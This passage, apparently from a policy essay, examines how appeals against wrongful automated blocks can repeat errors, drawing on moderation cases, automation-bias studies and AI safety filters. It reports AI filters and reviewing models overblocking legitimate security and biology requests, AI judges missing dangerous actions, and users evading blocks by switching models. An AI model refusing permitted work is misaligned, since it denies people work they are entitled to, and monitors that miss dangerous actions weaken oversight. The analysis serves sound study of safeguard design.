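The *Freedman* decision gave the final say to a court instead of the censor. Online platforms usually keep the original decision and the appeal within the same organisation. According to TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide to common practice, reviewers often handle appeals with the same tools and structures used for the original decisions, sometimes with little or no extra information. This keeps decisions consistent, but if the original process caused the mistake, the appeal is likely to repeat it.

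An early Oversight Board case shows how that can happen. An Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture with eight photographs to teach people the symptoms of breast cancer. Five showed uncovered nipples. Meta's rules allow this for medical purposes, and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese, but a nudity classifier removed the post. Running the classifier again would have produced the same result, because it did not take the words into account.

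Meta then improved its systems' ability to use text in images as evidence. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send to human review an additional 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed automatically.

Human reviewers do not always judge independently either. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten scans and deliberately wrong for 12 of the other 40.

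| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the scans right after a wrong suggestion. The effect may not be the same size in appeals. The radiologists had several categories to choose from, and the ten correct suggestions at the start gave them a reason to trust the system. An appeals reviewer sees the machine's mistakes every day and can read the user's objection.

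De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found a more encouraging result in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They studied workers at a child maltreatment hotline who used a tool that scored the risk in each report. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The study was not a controlled experiment, so other differences between the cases may have contributed.

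The hotline workers had their own information about each report, while the radiologists had only the scan and the suggestion, which probably explains part of the difference in results. This suggests that a reviewer who learns where the student works and the purpose of her experiment is much more likely to overturn a mistake than one who sees only her question and a high risk score. An operator could also hide the score until the reviewer has reached a view.

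An AI reviewer can repeat an earlier mistake even when it isn't deferring to the earlier decision. In Yang's tests, one AI judge also missed about half of the dangerous actions that another had missed, though the overlap in wrongful blocks could be different. A reviewing model can also be stricter than the filter it is meant to correct, as Gemini 2.5 Flash was with harmless security prompts.

The Digital Services Act tries to secure a fresh judgement by forbidding platforms to decide complaints solely by automated means. EFF, a digital rights group, goes further and recommends that human moderators decide all appeals. Neither rule is enough if the reviewer tends to approve whatever the machine decided. A better test would be to slip known mistakes into the reviewers' queue and count how many they correct. Unlike a reversal rate, that would measure *c* directly.

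### Restoring what the person lost

In January 2024, almost nine years after the lawsuit over Michigan's program began, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each. This was more than the state had wrongly claimed from them. Michigan had already repaid lost benefits to people it had wrongly accused, though many spent the money on legal fees from their appeals.

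Repayment could not undo the harm done in the meantime. Carr describes people who lost their homes to foreclosure, had their cars repossessed or went bankrupt. Some became homeless, and some were still failing credit checks when the case ended. The accusations also disrupted their search for work, which was why they had needed the benefits. For these people *d* was high even though they won and got their money back.

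Refusing a prompt rarely does this kind of damage, and releasing the answer soon afterwards restores most of its value. But a block can have other effects. Anthropic charges for some refused requests, and OpenAI applies a stricter setting to accounts it rates as risky. A reviewer who releases the student's answer should therefore also clear the flag from her account.

Platforms have had this problem with strikes, the penalties that build up on an account after each violation. The Oversight Board warns that automated systems act so fast that wrongful strikes can disable an account before anyone corrects them. YouTube largely avoided this in 2020 by withholding most strikes. An AI company that overblocks on purpose could likewise wait to count first-layer flags against users until a second check confirms them.

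The Digital Services Act's complaint rules oblige a platform to reverse a mistaken decision without undue delay, but not to make up for what the user lost while the decision was in force.

### Users who leave and questions nobody asks

Some wrongly blocked users get around the block by switching models. Hugging Face did so within a single investigation, and the product engineer whose security review Claude Code stopped also switched. In an SC Media article, Krell, a practitioner at Suzu Labs, reports staying on Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. These individual cases show that users leave, but not how many.

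Switching to another model may work out well for a blocked user. Hugging Face found that running its own model also kept the attacker's data and the company's stolen credentials in-house. Bianco argues that most organisations lack the skill to switch models during an attack, and that they should prepare a replacement and track how often their usual model refuses. He also thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, a wrongful block does serious harm mainly to teams that haven't prepared a replacement.

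The safeguard gets weaker when users leave. A company can link suspicious requests over time only while people use its service. If defenders move to models that nobody monitors, the company also loses the harmless traffic it needs to train a more precise classifier. The number of wrongful blocks falls because users who left no longer trigger the filter, and this could be mistaken for an improvement.

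Questions that people never ask are harder still to count. The Supreme Court judged, without measuring the effect, that a censor's refusal would discourage exhibitors even after a temporary hold had ended. Direct evidence for AI services is lacking, but an operator could look for it when it narrows a filter. For example, if biologists' questions doubled in the months after Anthropic's August update while their other use stayed the same, some of the increase would probably be questions they had been holding back. New users and publicity could cause a similar rise, so the company would need to follow the same accounts before and after the update.

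### Uneven burdens

Wrongful blocks affect some people more than others, and an appeal process can widen the gap. According to leaked Meta documents cited by EFF, systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. That figure is presumably a share of the systems' deletions, not of all nonviolent Arabic posts. EFF also reports that automated systems repeatedly misclassify LGBTQ+ content as sexually explicit.

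Some of the causes are in the training data. EFF cites research from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, which found inconsistent and inaccurate labels on examples in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. Companies had hired too few speakers of these languages to label the examples. A second classifier trained on the same labels would make the same errors, and a reviewer who relied on a translation might too.

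We can't expect appeals to even this out, because the same people may find them harder to use. TSPA notes that users often avoid complicated procedures because they doubt that they can write a successful appeal or that anyone will listen. Writing in a second language makes this worse. On its Digital Services Act page, OpenAI asks people to write in English. It translates messages in other languages internally and replies in English.

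Review that depends on appeals can leave one group with more uncorrected blocks than another, even when the filter treats both equally. For example, a filter might wrongly block 100 requests from each of two groups. If users in the first group appeal 20% of their blocks and reviewers correct 80% of those appealed, 84 blocks remain uncorrected, compared with 98 in the second group if users appeal 5% and reviewers correct 40% of those.

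The evidence on AI refusals is much thinner than the evidence on platforms. HealMed's higher refusal rates in Swahili and Zulu were based on a handful of answers. Meta's record in Arabic doesn't show how often a biology filter wrongly blocks researchers who write in Arabic. To find out, an operator would have to sample its blocks in each language and have fluent experts judge them.
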